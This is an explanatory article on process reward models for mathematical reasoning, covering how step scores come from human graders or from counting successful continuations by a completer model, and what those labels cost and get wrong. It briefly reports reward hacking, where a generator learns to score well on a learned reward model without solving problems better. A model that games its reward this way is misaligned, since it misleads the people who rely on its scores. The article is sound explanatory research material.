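# Process reward models that score partial reasoning by how often another model can finish it correctly

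## What problem do scores for partial reasoning solve?

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a written solution one step at a time. The solutions come from large language models, which solve more math problems when they write out their reasoning before answering. This written reasoning is the *rationale* (many papers say chain of thought), and the model that writes it is the *generator*. A rationale is divided into *steps*, usually a line or a sentence each. The problem and the first few steps together form a *prefix*, and a score for partial reasoning is a number assigned to a prefix. Human graders supplied the first such scores. Since 2023, researchers have also produced them automatically by having a second language model, the *completer*, finish the solution from the prefix many times. The score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer.

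### Rewarding only the answer

Much of the training that makes language models reason well uses no step scores. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the generator writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one (the *reference answer*), and training makes the generator more likely to produce the solutions whose answers matched. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method's usual name.

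The reward is a single number for the whole solution. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common version of the method, compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. It then applies the resulting credit equally to every token, or word fragment, of that solution (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). A decisive step therefore gets the same credit as one that contributes nothing.

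*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes two solutions that show how a reward based only on the final answer can misjudge reasoning. The first problem asks for the distance between a bird's two homes, given that it flies south for 10 hours at 30 miles per hour, north for 2 hours at 18, and south again for 5 hours at 22. The generator correctly calculated legs of 300, 36 and 110 miles, but then added all three to get 446 instead of subtracting the northward leg to get 374. Because the answer is wrong, the solution gets no reward, and the three correct steps are penalized as much as the faulty one. The second problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The generator found that he uses 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a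 day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. Because 12 is correct, the solution gets the full reward despite the nonsensical step.

Errors like the one in the bird example average out to some extent over many samples, because solutions that contain a good step succeed more often than solutions that lack it. Hard problems require a great many samples. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) points out that most generated solutions to such problems contain an error somewhere, so marking another one wrong gives little information about where the error is. The paper makes this point about models that grade solutions, but a generator trained on the same verdicts faces the same difficulty. Errors like the one in the mask example need not average out at all, because training on answers will preserve a bad step that repeatedly leads to right answers.

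The method still works despite these problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a version of the model on two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek left out learned reward models for answers or steps after observing that they are prone to *reward hacking*, in which the generator learns to score well without getting better at solving problems. The team had tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's history, gives further reasons for dropping them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Step scores therefore have to add something to rule-based rewards, which take little compute and already get results.

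### Reward models, best-of-N and majority voting

Checking an answer requires a reference answer, which a user with a new problem does not have. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a solution is correct without one. They used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that they released with the paper, most of them for training. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a generator, labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. Such a model is called an *outcome reward model*. Its labels are very easy to produce, but they have the same flaw as the answer check, because a solution that reaches the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning is still labeled right.

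At test time, Cobbe's team sampled 100 new solutions per problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called *best-of-N*. This raised accuracy about as much as making the generator thirty times larger would have. Sampling more solutions helped up to about 400 per problem, after which accuracy fell, probably because larger samples contain more wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly.

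*Majority voting* has the generator solve a problem many times and selects the most frequent final answer, so it needs no scorer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used it with 40 samples per problem to raise the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Any reward model that selects among solutions should at least beat majority voting.

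### Step labels from people

A process reward model learns from a label on every step. Uesato's team at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison, on a natural language task, of feedback on each step and feedback on the final answer. They used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. To get the step labels, they showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a generated solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. They counted the steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

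The study measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one bad step. One generator was trained to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, which is a form of feedback on steps. Another was given a few worked examples and then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each generator produced 96 solutions per test problem, and the final one was chosen by either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

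| Generator trained on | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

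Training on answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as training on full human solutions, but considerably more of those correct answers came from bad reasoning. The last two rows are harder to interpret. The process reward model beat the outcome reward model by less than a percentage point on each measure, and the trace figures are noisy. The 4.4% could be anything from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object. The process reward model also started from the outcome reward model's weights, because there were too few step labels to train it from scratch, so the two models were not fully independent.

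In mathematics, labels on final answers seem to carry a good deal of information about individual steps, which bears directly on automatic scoring. Uesato and colleagues had their outcome reward model predict after every step whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, so a model trained to predict whether the answer is correct ends up checking steps. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

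Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI extended the comparison with far more labelling and with problems from MATH, a much harder collection than GSM8K. A fine-tuned GPT-4 generated the solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meaning valid but not advancing the solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly picked solutions that the current process reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

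To test the reward models, the team generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and let each method choose one. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew as there were more solutions to choose from. The methods ranked in the same order on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, choosing the right answer for 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3% of the questions.

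The 78% measures how often the scorer picked a good solution from 1,860 attempts. The study did not use the scores to train the generator. The two reward models also learned from different data. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many solutions, drawn evenly, while the process reward model's set was weighted heavily towards failures. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, though the large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. These runs may also explain the near-tie on GSM8K, because a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels, and Uesato's team had only a small number of step labels. OpenAI also claimed a safety benefit for step labels in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*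 (2023).

### What human labels cost

Grading a step takes someone who can follow the mathematics. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on grade-school problems, and 21 passed by finding the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. Four of those 21 later disagreed with the others so often that the team discarded their work, about a fifth of all the training labels. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. At first, the annotators also wrote a corrected version of each faulty step, but the team found it too hard to explain precisely what a usable correction looked like.

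Even the annotators who passed found some cases difficult. When judging whether the reasoning behind a correct final answer was sound throughout, two raters agreed 87% of the time. Most such solutions are sound, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Checking the final answer doesn't help with solutions that have right answers but doubtful steps, and people don't judge them very consistently either.

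OpenAI's effort was much larger and also discarded labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and trained on about 800,000, after removing those used only for quality control and those on solutions that a labeller could not finish labelling. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' judgement at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. All the solutions came from a single generator. Another generator will make different mistakes, and *VeriGate* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch among the known weaknesses of process reward models. Collecting new labels for each new generator would require more human labelling.

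Human labeling also costs more as the reasoning gets longer and harder. A GSM8K problem takes between two and eight steps, and reasoning models write far more than that. Yang and colleagues note that direct human evaluation gets more expensive as rationales lengthen, and that graders may need help from a model when problems approach the limit of expert ability. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still rates human labels as the high-fidelity source, which other pipelines use as a benchmark or as seed data, but describes them as limited in scale.

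### Letting another model finish the solution

*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the graders with a completer. It borrows from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs can use to judge a position by playing the game out from it many times and counting the wins. *Math-Shepherd* has the completer finish a prefix many times and counts the *continuations* whose final answer matches the reference answer. In the bird problem, a competent completer given the three correct legs only has to combine them, so many of its continuations should reach 374. Once the line with 446 is included, most would probably repeat the mistake. The drop in the count points to the fourth step without anyone having to read the solution. The method still needs a reference answer for every problem, and it doesn't test everything the human graders were asked to judge. Uesato and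 colleagues had told their annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if what it said was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Counting continuations tests something close to the second condition, for one particular completer, but not the first.

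## How is a step score computed from continuations?

A step score estimates the probability that a completer will reach the reference answer from a given prefix, called the prefix's *success rate*. The success rate can't be observed directly, so the estimate comes either from counting successes among a handful of continuations or from a model trained on such counts.

### Turning solutions into labels

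In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang and colleagues generated solutions to label by training models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed duplicates, which left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

They cut each solution after its first step, after its second, and so on to the end. From every cut, the completer wrote N = 8 continuations. It was Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics that the team had fine-tuned on worked problems. If K of the N continuations reach the reference answer, the step just before the cut can get either of two labels:

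soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, and 0 if K = 0

The soft label estimates how often the completer reaches the correct answer from a given step. The hard label marks the step as good if the completer reaches the correct answer at least once.

An invented problem shows how the two can disagree. A cinema has 12 rows of 15 seats, sells two thirds of the seats at 9 dollars each, and then refunds 10 tickets. How much money does it keep? The answer is 990 dollars. Suppose a generator writes the four steps below, and a fairly weak completer makes 8 attempts from each prefix. The last column gives each step's *progress*, which is the change in success rate from before the step to after it, estimated from the counts.

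| Prefix ends with | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 4 | (0.5) | none | none |
| Step 1: 12 × 15 = 180 seats | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Step 2: two thirds of 180 is 120 tickets | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Step 3: with 10 refunds, 120 + 10 = 130 tickets | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Step 4: 130 × 9 = 1,170 dollars | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

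Step 3 mistakenly adds the refunded tickets instead of subtracting them. In one of the eight attempts to continue from that step, the completer corrected this and multiplied 110 by 9. One correct completion is enough to give step 3 a good hard label, so the hard labels place the first error at step 4, even though the multiplication there is correct. The soft labels drop sharply at step 3, where the mistake is.

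### Training a model on the labels

A new problem comes without a reference answer, so scoring its solutions falls to a process reward model trained on the labels. For each step i it outputs a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy between these outputs and the labels yᵢ:

loss = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

If a step has the hard label 1, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an output of 0.1 adds 2.30. If a step has the soft label 0.875, the loss is smallest when the output is also 0.875. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because this let them use ordinary language-model training code, with two entries in the model's vocabulary standing for "has potential" and "no potential".

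They ranked whole solutions by their lowest step score, as Lightman and colleagues had done, because one bad step can ruin a solution and an average would hide it. They also tried combining the scores with majority voting by adding up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer and picking the answer with the largest total.

One example comes from a Hungarian national exam. The first term of an arithmetic sequence is 18, the first six terms have the same sum as the first seven, and the task is to find the 13th term. From 256 candidates, the process reward model selected a solution that reaches the right answer, −18, and every step score printed for it is at least 0.85. An outcome reward model ranked highest a solution ending in −8. The second step of that solution gets the sum of the first six terms wrong, and the process reward model's score falls from 0.99 to 0.53 there and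 to 0.38 later. The solution with the right answer also has an error in its second step, as printed. It gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between terms, instead of 108 + 15d, but the step still scored 0.85.

### Sampling error

With eight continuations a soft label can take only nine values, and luck decides between neighbouring ones. The typical distance between the label and the true success rate q is its standard error:

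standard error = √( q(1 − q) / N )

The standard error is about 0.18 at q = 0.5 and N = 8, and halving it takes four times as many continuations. In the cinema example, the rise from 6 successes to 7 is well within the noise, so it doesn't show that step 2 helped. The fall from 7 to 1 is very unlikely to be chance.

Drawing more continuations makes soft labels steadily more accurate, but it also makes a wrong step more likely to get a hard label of "good", because one successful continuation is enough. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability q in each of N continuations, the step gets that label with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. When q is 10%, this probability is 0.34 for N = 4 and 0.57 for N = 8.

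Sampling only a few continuations can cause the opposite mistake, because the completer may fail every time even from a correct step. The table shows both risks for a hypothetical case in which the completer succeeds 50% of the time after a correct step and 10% of the time after a wrong one, and correct steps outnumber wrong ones three to one.

| Continuations per prefix | Correct step gets a bad label | Wrong step gets a good label | Share of hard labels that are right |
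|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.57 | 85% |
| 16 | under 0.001 | 0.81 | 80% |

Peiyi Wang and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they labelled 160 steps by hand, from solutions to GSM8K training problems, and had several completers label the same steps. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as completer, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at N = 4, but agreement fell as N grew. The team attributed the fall to false positives, consistent with the arithmetic. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as N increased.

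The better labels did not produce a noticeably better reward model in that study. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) did find a difference in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. They trained reward models on MATH problems with 8 continuations per prefix and tested how accurately each classified individual steps as correct or incorrect. Accuracy was 70.1% with soft labels, 63.3% with hard labels, and 64.2% for a third model trained on pairs of alternative next steps, where the counts determined which step was preferable. The two findings are compatible because choosing a good solution from a large pool requires less accuracy than judging every step, and GSM8K is easier than MATH. Luo and colleagues also note that MiPS, a similar labelling method from Zihan Wang and colleagues (2024), uses the soft label.

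A threshold somewhere above zero is another way to deal with lucky recoveries. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and label the step good only if the ratio is above 0.5. In the cinema example the ratio for step 3 is 0.125 / 0.5, or 0.25, so the faulty step now gets a bad label. They settled on the threshold after looking at 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset. Completers had still reached the right answer from some of the steps that people had marked wrong. (The actual estimates average two completers and weight each continuation by how improbable the completer found its text, but plain counts show the idea.)

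### How good were the labels?

The 86% figure comes from only 160 steps, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. It was also measured with a better completer than the one that produced the training data. The measured completer had 70 billion parameters, while the one used for training data had 7 billion and ran at N = 8, by which point the accuracy of hard labels had already started to fall. All 160 steps come from grade-school problems.

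Continuations matched human labels more often than the automatic alternatives of the time. A 13-billion-parameter completer sampling four continuations per step (N = 4) agreed with the human labels 85.0% of the time. One alternative marks a step as correct if the number it arrives at also appears in a step of the reference solution, and it agreed 75.0% of the time. Another uses a language model to judge whether the step agrees in meaning with some step of the reference solution, and it agreed 61.3% or 75.6% of the time, depending on the model. Both methods penalize a solution for taking a valid route that the reference solution doesn't take, whereas a completer only has to reach the correct answer.

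Peiyi Wang and colleagues also compared completers by measuring how far their labels were from the human ones. Larger completers produced better labels, and the training data mattered too. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on three datasets: the GSM8K training set, the same set without the problems that the 160 steps belonged to, and MetaMATH, an enlarged version of the training set. Removing those problems made the labels much worse. The researchers concluded that a completer's training data should include the problems it will be used on.

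That advice is sensible for labelling a fixed training set. A completer trained on a problem will seldom fail to finish it from a correct prefix, so it mislabels fewer correct steps. But the completer that produced the 86% figure had trained on MetaMATH, which contains versions of the problems it was labelling. Its labels would probably be less accurate on unfamiliar problems, because the score partly measures the completer's familiarity with the problem.

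### Choosing among 256 solutions

The main test of the reward models was best-of-N with 256 solutions per problem. The MATH results use the same 500 held-out problems as Lightman and colleagues, and every reported number is the average of three rounds of sampling.

| Generator | Test | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Process reward model with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
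| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Llemma 34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | MATH | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| Llemma 34B | MATH | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek 67B | MATH | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

The accuracies are out of date, since much smaller models now do far better on MATH, but the comparison between columns is still informative. The process reward model beat the outcome reward model by about one point on GSM8K and by two to four on MATH, where solutions are longer and step labels can add more. When both models also used voting, the lead on MATH shrank to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

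With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy kept rising as the number of candidate solutions grew, but with 7-billion-parameter reward models it declined. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar decline beyond about 400 candidates. When a small reward model chose among a large generator's solutions, it did worse than majority voting. Peiyi Wang and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train generators, which improved the generators' accuracy.

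On MATH, *Math-Shepherd*'s automatic labels did better than PRM800K's human ones. *Math-Shepherd* gives two possible explanations. Its dataset was four times larger, and PRM800K consists of GPT-4 solutions, which look different from those of the open models in the test. Later studies suggest that the match between training solutions and generator mattered a good deal. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and had them choose among 128 solutions from three small generators unrelated to either dataset. PRM800K did better each time, with 35.8% against 34.6%, 56.2% against 48.8%, and 62.2% against 55.8%. Luo and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini Pro, which reached 67.2% on MATH by majority vote over 64 solutions. Weighting the votes with a reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data did not change the score.

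### What labelling costs

Continuations cost less than human grading, but the method needs a great many. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, put the average *Math-Shepherd* solution at six to seven steps. With 440,000 solutions and 8 continuations per step, that comes to between 21 and 25 million continuations.

The number of tokens needed to label a solution also grows faster than the solution's length. For example, a solution might have ten steps of 40 tokens each, with eight continuations sampled from the end of each step. A continuation from step 1 has nine steps left to write, one from step 2 has eight, and so on, so one continuation from every step adds up to 45 steps. Eight from every step come to 14,400 tokens, all to label 400 tokens of reasoning. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the number of tokens generated.

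### Searching for the first error

Labelling a solution takes fewer continuations if it stops at the first error. Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model needs no labels beyond that point. OmegaPRM, the method of Luo and colleagues, looks for the first error by binary search. It cuts a solution with a wrong answer in the middle and draws 8 continuations from that point. If any succeeds, the error must be in the second half. If none does, it is probably in the first half. The search repeats on the suspect half until one step is left. For a solution of M steps with k continuations per test, the number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM.

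Suppose the error in the ten-step solution is at step 7. The search tests the prefixes ending at steps 5, 8, 7 and 6, which takes 32 continuations and about 4,500 tokens. Labelling every step would take 80 continuations and 14,400 tokens.

Luo and colleagues state openly that the search assumes no false positives or negatives, meaning that at least one continuation succeeds from every sound prefix and none succeeds from a prefix that contains an error. The cinema example breaks this assumption. The test after step 2 gives 7 successes and correctly sends the search to the second half. The test after step 3 gives 1 success, so the search treats step 3 as sound and places the error at step 4. In a longer solution, a misleading test can do more damage because it rules out half of the remaining steps and the search never goes back to them. As calculated above, a completer that recovers from an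 error 10% of the time gives this kind of misleading result 57% of the time with 8 continuations.

On very easy problems, the completer reaches the correct answer from too many bad prefixes, and on very hard ones it fails from good prefixes. To reduce this risk, the team ran 32 attempts at each of the 12,000 training problems and dropped only those that the model always or never solved.

OmegaPRM also saves by reusing its continuations. Every continuation drawn during a search is itself a solution, and if its answer is wrong it contains an error that another search can find. The method stores them all in a tree and chooses which one to search next, with a preference for short continuations that went wrong from a prefix with a high success rate. The main part of the priority score is

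priority = 0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length / 500)

where c is the share of successes from the prefix and length is in tokens. A wrong continuation of 500 tokens gets 0.83 if 7 in 8 attempts from its prefix succeeded, and 0.49 if only 1 in 8 did. A second term favours parts of the tree that the search has seldom visited. The preference resembles OpenAI's choice of convincing wrong solutions for its human labellers. Mistakes from promising positions are avoidable ones, and a reward model that can spot them should be more useful.

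With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 labelled examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, or 75 times as many. Binary search explains at most a fourfold increase, because the method divides a solution into about 16 pieces and finding one piece in 16 takes four tests. The rest comes from the tree, so many of the 15 million examples share most of their text and are probably less useful than the same number from separate solutions. The team trained on a random tenth of them.

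The resulting reward model raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH to 69.4%. The paper compares this with 51% for a single attempt, but most of the improvement comes from majority voting, and the reward model adds 2.2 points. With Gemma 2 27B, an open model, accuracy was 54.7% with voting and 58.2% with the reward model.

Sun and colleagues measured the saving from search on its own. They labelled 800 wrong solutions, from a dataset where the average length is ten steps, in three ways. Sequential search tests prefixes from the beginning and stops at the first error. Their own version of binary search makes two changes. It starts earlier in the solution for hard problems and later for easy ones, since the team had found that models tend to go wrong early on hard problems. It also adjusts the number of continuations, drawing at least 16 and continuing until 10 have succeeded, up to 72. The other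 two methods always drew 48. Dividing the totals by 800 gives the cost of one solution:

| Method | Prefixes tested | Continuations | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential search | 5.3 | 262 | 95,800 |
| Binary search | 3.3 | 167 | 53,200 |
| Adaptive binary search | 3.2 | 88 | 34,100 |

Ordinary binary search used 36% fewer continuations and 45% fewer tokens than sequential search. The reduction is smaller than logarithmic scaling would suggest because sequential search also stops at the first error, on average about halfway through. The adaptive version used 66% fewer continuations and 64% fewer tokens. Nearly all of the further reduction came from varying the number of continuations, since it tested almost as many prefixes as ordinary binary search. Labelling the full dataset of 50,000 steps took four A100 GPUs about 260 hours, or roughly 75 seconds of GPU time per label.

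### Spending continuations where they are needed

Ma and colleagues extended the idea of varying the number of continuations. Their method, AMCS (Adaptive Monte Carlo Search), starts with 6 continuations from a prefix and sorts them into three groups by their length and the completer's confidence in them. It then draws more continuations for whichever group has the most uncertain success rate. It stops when the estimates are precise enough or the total reaches 32.

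Prefixes with a success rate below 0.2 needed 6.9 continuations on average, those above 0.8 needed 7.1, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 needed 20.0. The paper compares this with a fixed allowance of 16. Varying the number of continuations in this way makes every label about equally precise. According to the standard error formula, 20 continuations at a success rate of 0.5 give a standard error of 0.11, and so do 7 continuations at 0.1 or 0.9.

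The number of continuations saved depends on how many prefixes are clear-cut. If six prefixes in a ten-step solution need 7 continuations each and four need 20, the total is 122 instead of the fixed allowance's 160, or 24% fewer. If most prefixes are uncertain, the method uses more continuations than the fixed allowance. Stopping early can also underrate a prefix. One with a true success rate of 20% fails six times in a row about a quarter of the time, and a rule that stopped there would record it as hopeless.

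In best-of-N tests with four generators, a reward model trained on the AMCS labels was 0.8 to 3.3 points more accurate than one trained on PRM800K, averaged over four benchmarks. However, Ma and colleagues write that their training problems came from GSM8K and MATH500, and MATH500 is also one of the four benchmarks. The two training datasets differ in several other ways, so the gain may not be due only to how AMCS allocates continuations.

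### Keeping the count

A soft label of 0.5 could come from 1 success in 2 attempts or from 50 in 100, and a reward model trained on the fraction alone has no way to express how sure it is. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM on the count itself. For each step the model outputs two numbers. The first, μ, is its estimate of the success rate. The second, κ, indicates how tightly its belief is concentrated around that estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with parameters α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. The probability that this belief assigns to K successes in N attempts is

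P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N, and B is the Beta function. Training makes the observed counts as probable as possible. Take step 2 of the cinema problem, with 7 successes in 8. A model that is certain that the success rate is 0.5 gives this count a probability of 0.03. A model with no idea, which considers every success rate equally likely, gives it 0.11. A model that is certain of 0.875 gives it 0.39. Being confidently wrong therefore costs more than being unsure. An additional penalty discourages high κ wherever μ is far from the observed share.

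The paper is only partly right that using a Beta distribution avoids treating a noisy fraction as exact. Ordinary cross-entropy on the fraction K/N is already, apart from constants, the negative log-likelihood of K successes in N attempts under a single predicted rate. The Beta distribution adds the second output.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematical problems with images, using a dataset with 16 continuations per prefix. When choosing among 16 solutions, BetaPRM was on average 1.29 to 3.37 points more accurate than a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying model. Some of that gain may come from the selection rule, which lowers the rank of solutions with many uncertain steps. BetaPRM was about as good as the standard model at finding individual wrong steps. The method doesn't reduce the number of continuations needed for labelling, but when the model is in use,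 sampling can stop once one solution is reliably ahead of the others. This cut the tokens generated by 17% to 34% compared with always drawing 16 solutions, while accuracy rose slightly.

### Replacing continuations with probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, including an answer that it didn't write. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use this to avoid continuations almost entirely. They show the model a problem q and measure how probable it finds the reference answer A, first without a step s and then with it. They do the same for M wrong answers, written W₁ to W_M here. The score of the step is

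score = [log p(A given q, s) − log p(A given q)] − (1/M) Σₘ [log p(Wₘ given q, s) − log p(Wₘ given q)]

If a step doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves the probability of a single wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.1, its score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A step that changes neither probability scores 0. The method uses four wrong answers per problem, most of them sampled from the model itself, and averages over four wordings of the prompt. It then rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 so they can serve as soft labels.

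Without the comparison to wrong answers, the score separated correct steps from incorrect ones worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.42. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Including the comparison raised the AUC to 0.77. A likely reason is that text that merely looks like progress makes every plausible answer more probable, and subtracting the term for wrong answers removes this effect.

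The formula uses five answers in four wordings, once for the bare problem and once for each step, so a ten-step solution requires 220 short probability calculations. The model doesn't have to generate any text for these calculations. Lee and colleagues found that this method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than drawing 8 continuations per step. The reduction in time is smaller because the model still has to process the text.

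Reward models trained on the new labels were also slightly better. ProcessBench is a set of solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, and its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty and error-free solutions. The average F1 score was 34.6 with the new labels and 27.7 with labels from continuations. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.765 and 0.759, so the new labels helped less with ranking steps than the F1 scores suggest. The new labels were unreliable for the earliest steps, when the answer is still far off. A mixed version that uses continuations for the first step and probabilities for the rest reached an F1 score of 36.8 and still saved 70% of the time and 82% of the tokens.

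The probability-based score is weak at the start of a solution because it measures how far a step moves the model's immediate guess, while continuations measure how often a model reaches the answer after working through the remaining steps. The two should largely agree near the end of a solution. After the first line of a long derivation, however, a model may be unable to guess the answer but still be likely to reach it by working through the rest.

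## Does the score tell whether a step is correct?

A step is *valid* if what it states is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Validity depends only on the text, whereas the success rate also depends on the model that finishes the solution. Researchers still often treat labels from continuations as showing whether a step is valid.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the term "process reward model" for a model that judges whether the current step is correct. They call a model that predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer a "value model", a term from reinforcement learning. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that the literature sometimes uses "process reward model" for the second kind too, as Li and colleagues do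 with BetaPRM.

### Where validity and success come apart

A valid step can score low because it leaves the completer with work it can't do. Suppose the problem is to add 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + … + 1/(99×100). Each term 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so nearly everything cancels and the sum is 99/100. Putting every term over the common denominator 100! is also a valid first step, because k(k+1) divides 100! for every k up to 99. But the completer then has to add 99 numerators of more than 150 digits each, and it will almost always fail.

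A completer can also reach the correct answer after a wrong step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution to the problem of adding the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly reaches 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime. A completer that checks this will find that 481 is 13 × 37 and still arrive at the correct answer, 3 + 37 = 40. A reward model trained on continuation labels gave the false claim that 481 is prime a score of 88.9 out of 100. In another solution in the paper, the same model gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23.

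Finally, wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer. Asked to simplify 16/64, a generator might cancel the two sixes and write 1/4. The answer is correct, so nearly every continuation succeeds and the step gets a soft label close to 1, although the same rule would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. The successful continuations here rely on the bad step, whereas in the prime-factor problem they have to reject it. Some of the repairs described below catch only errors that successful continuations have to reject.

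### How often right answers contain wrong steps

ProcessBench is the main test of whether a model can find invalid steps. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it from 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. For each solution, the model being tested must identify the first wrong step or say there is none. In one solution, the task is to find an angle n between 0 and 180 degrees with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568 to 208, but its third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign. The graders marked that step as the first error.

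The graders had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated over hard problems until the team gave them reference solutions. Three of up to five graders had to agree on each label. The team discarded the solutions without that agreement, about 30% of the total, so the benchmark leaves out the most debatable cases. Half of the solutions the team selected for grading in each subset had correct final answers, but many of those contained errors.

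| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Faulty solutions on which the first three graders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% |
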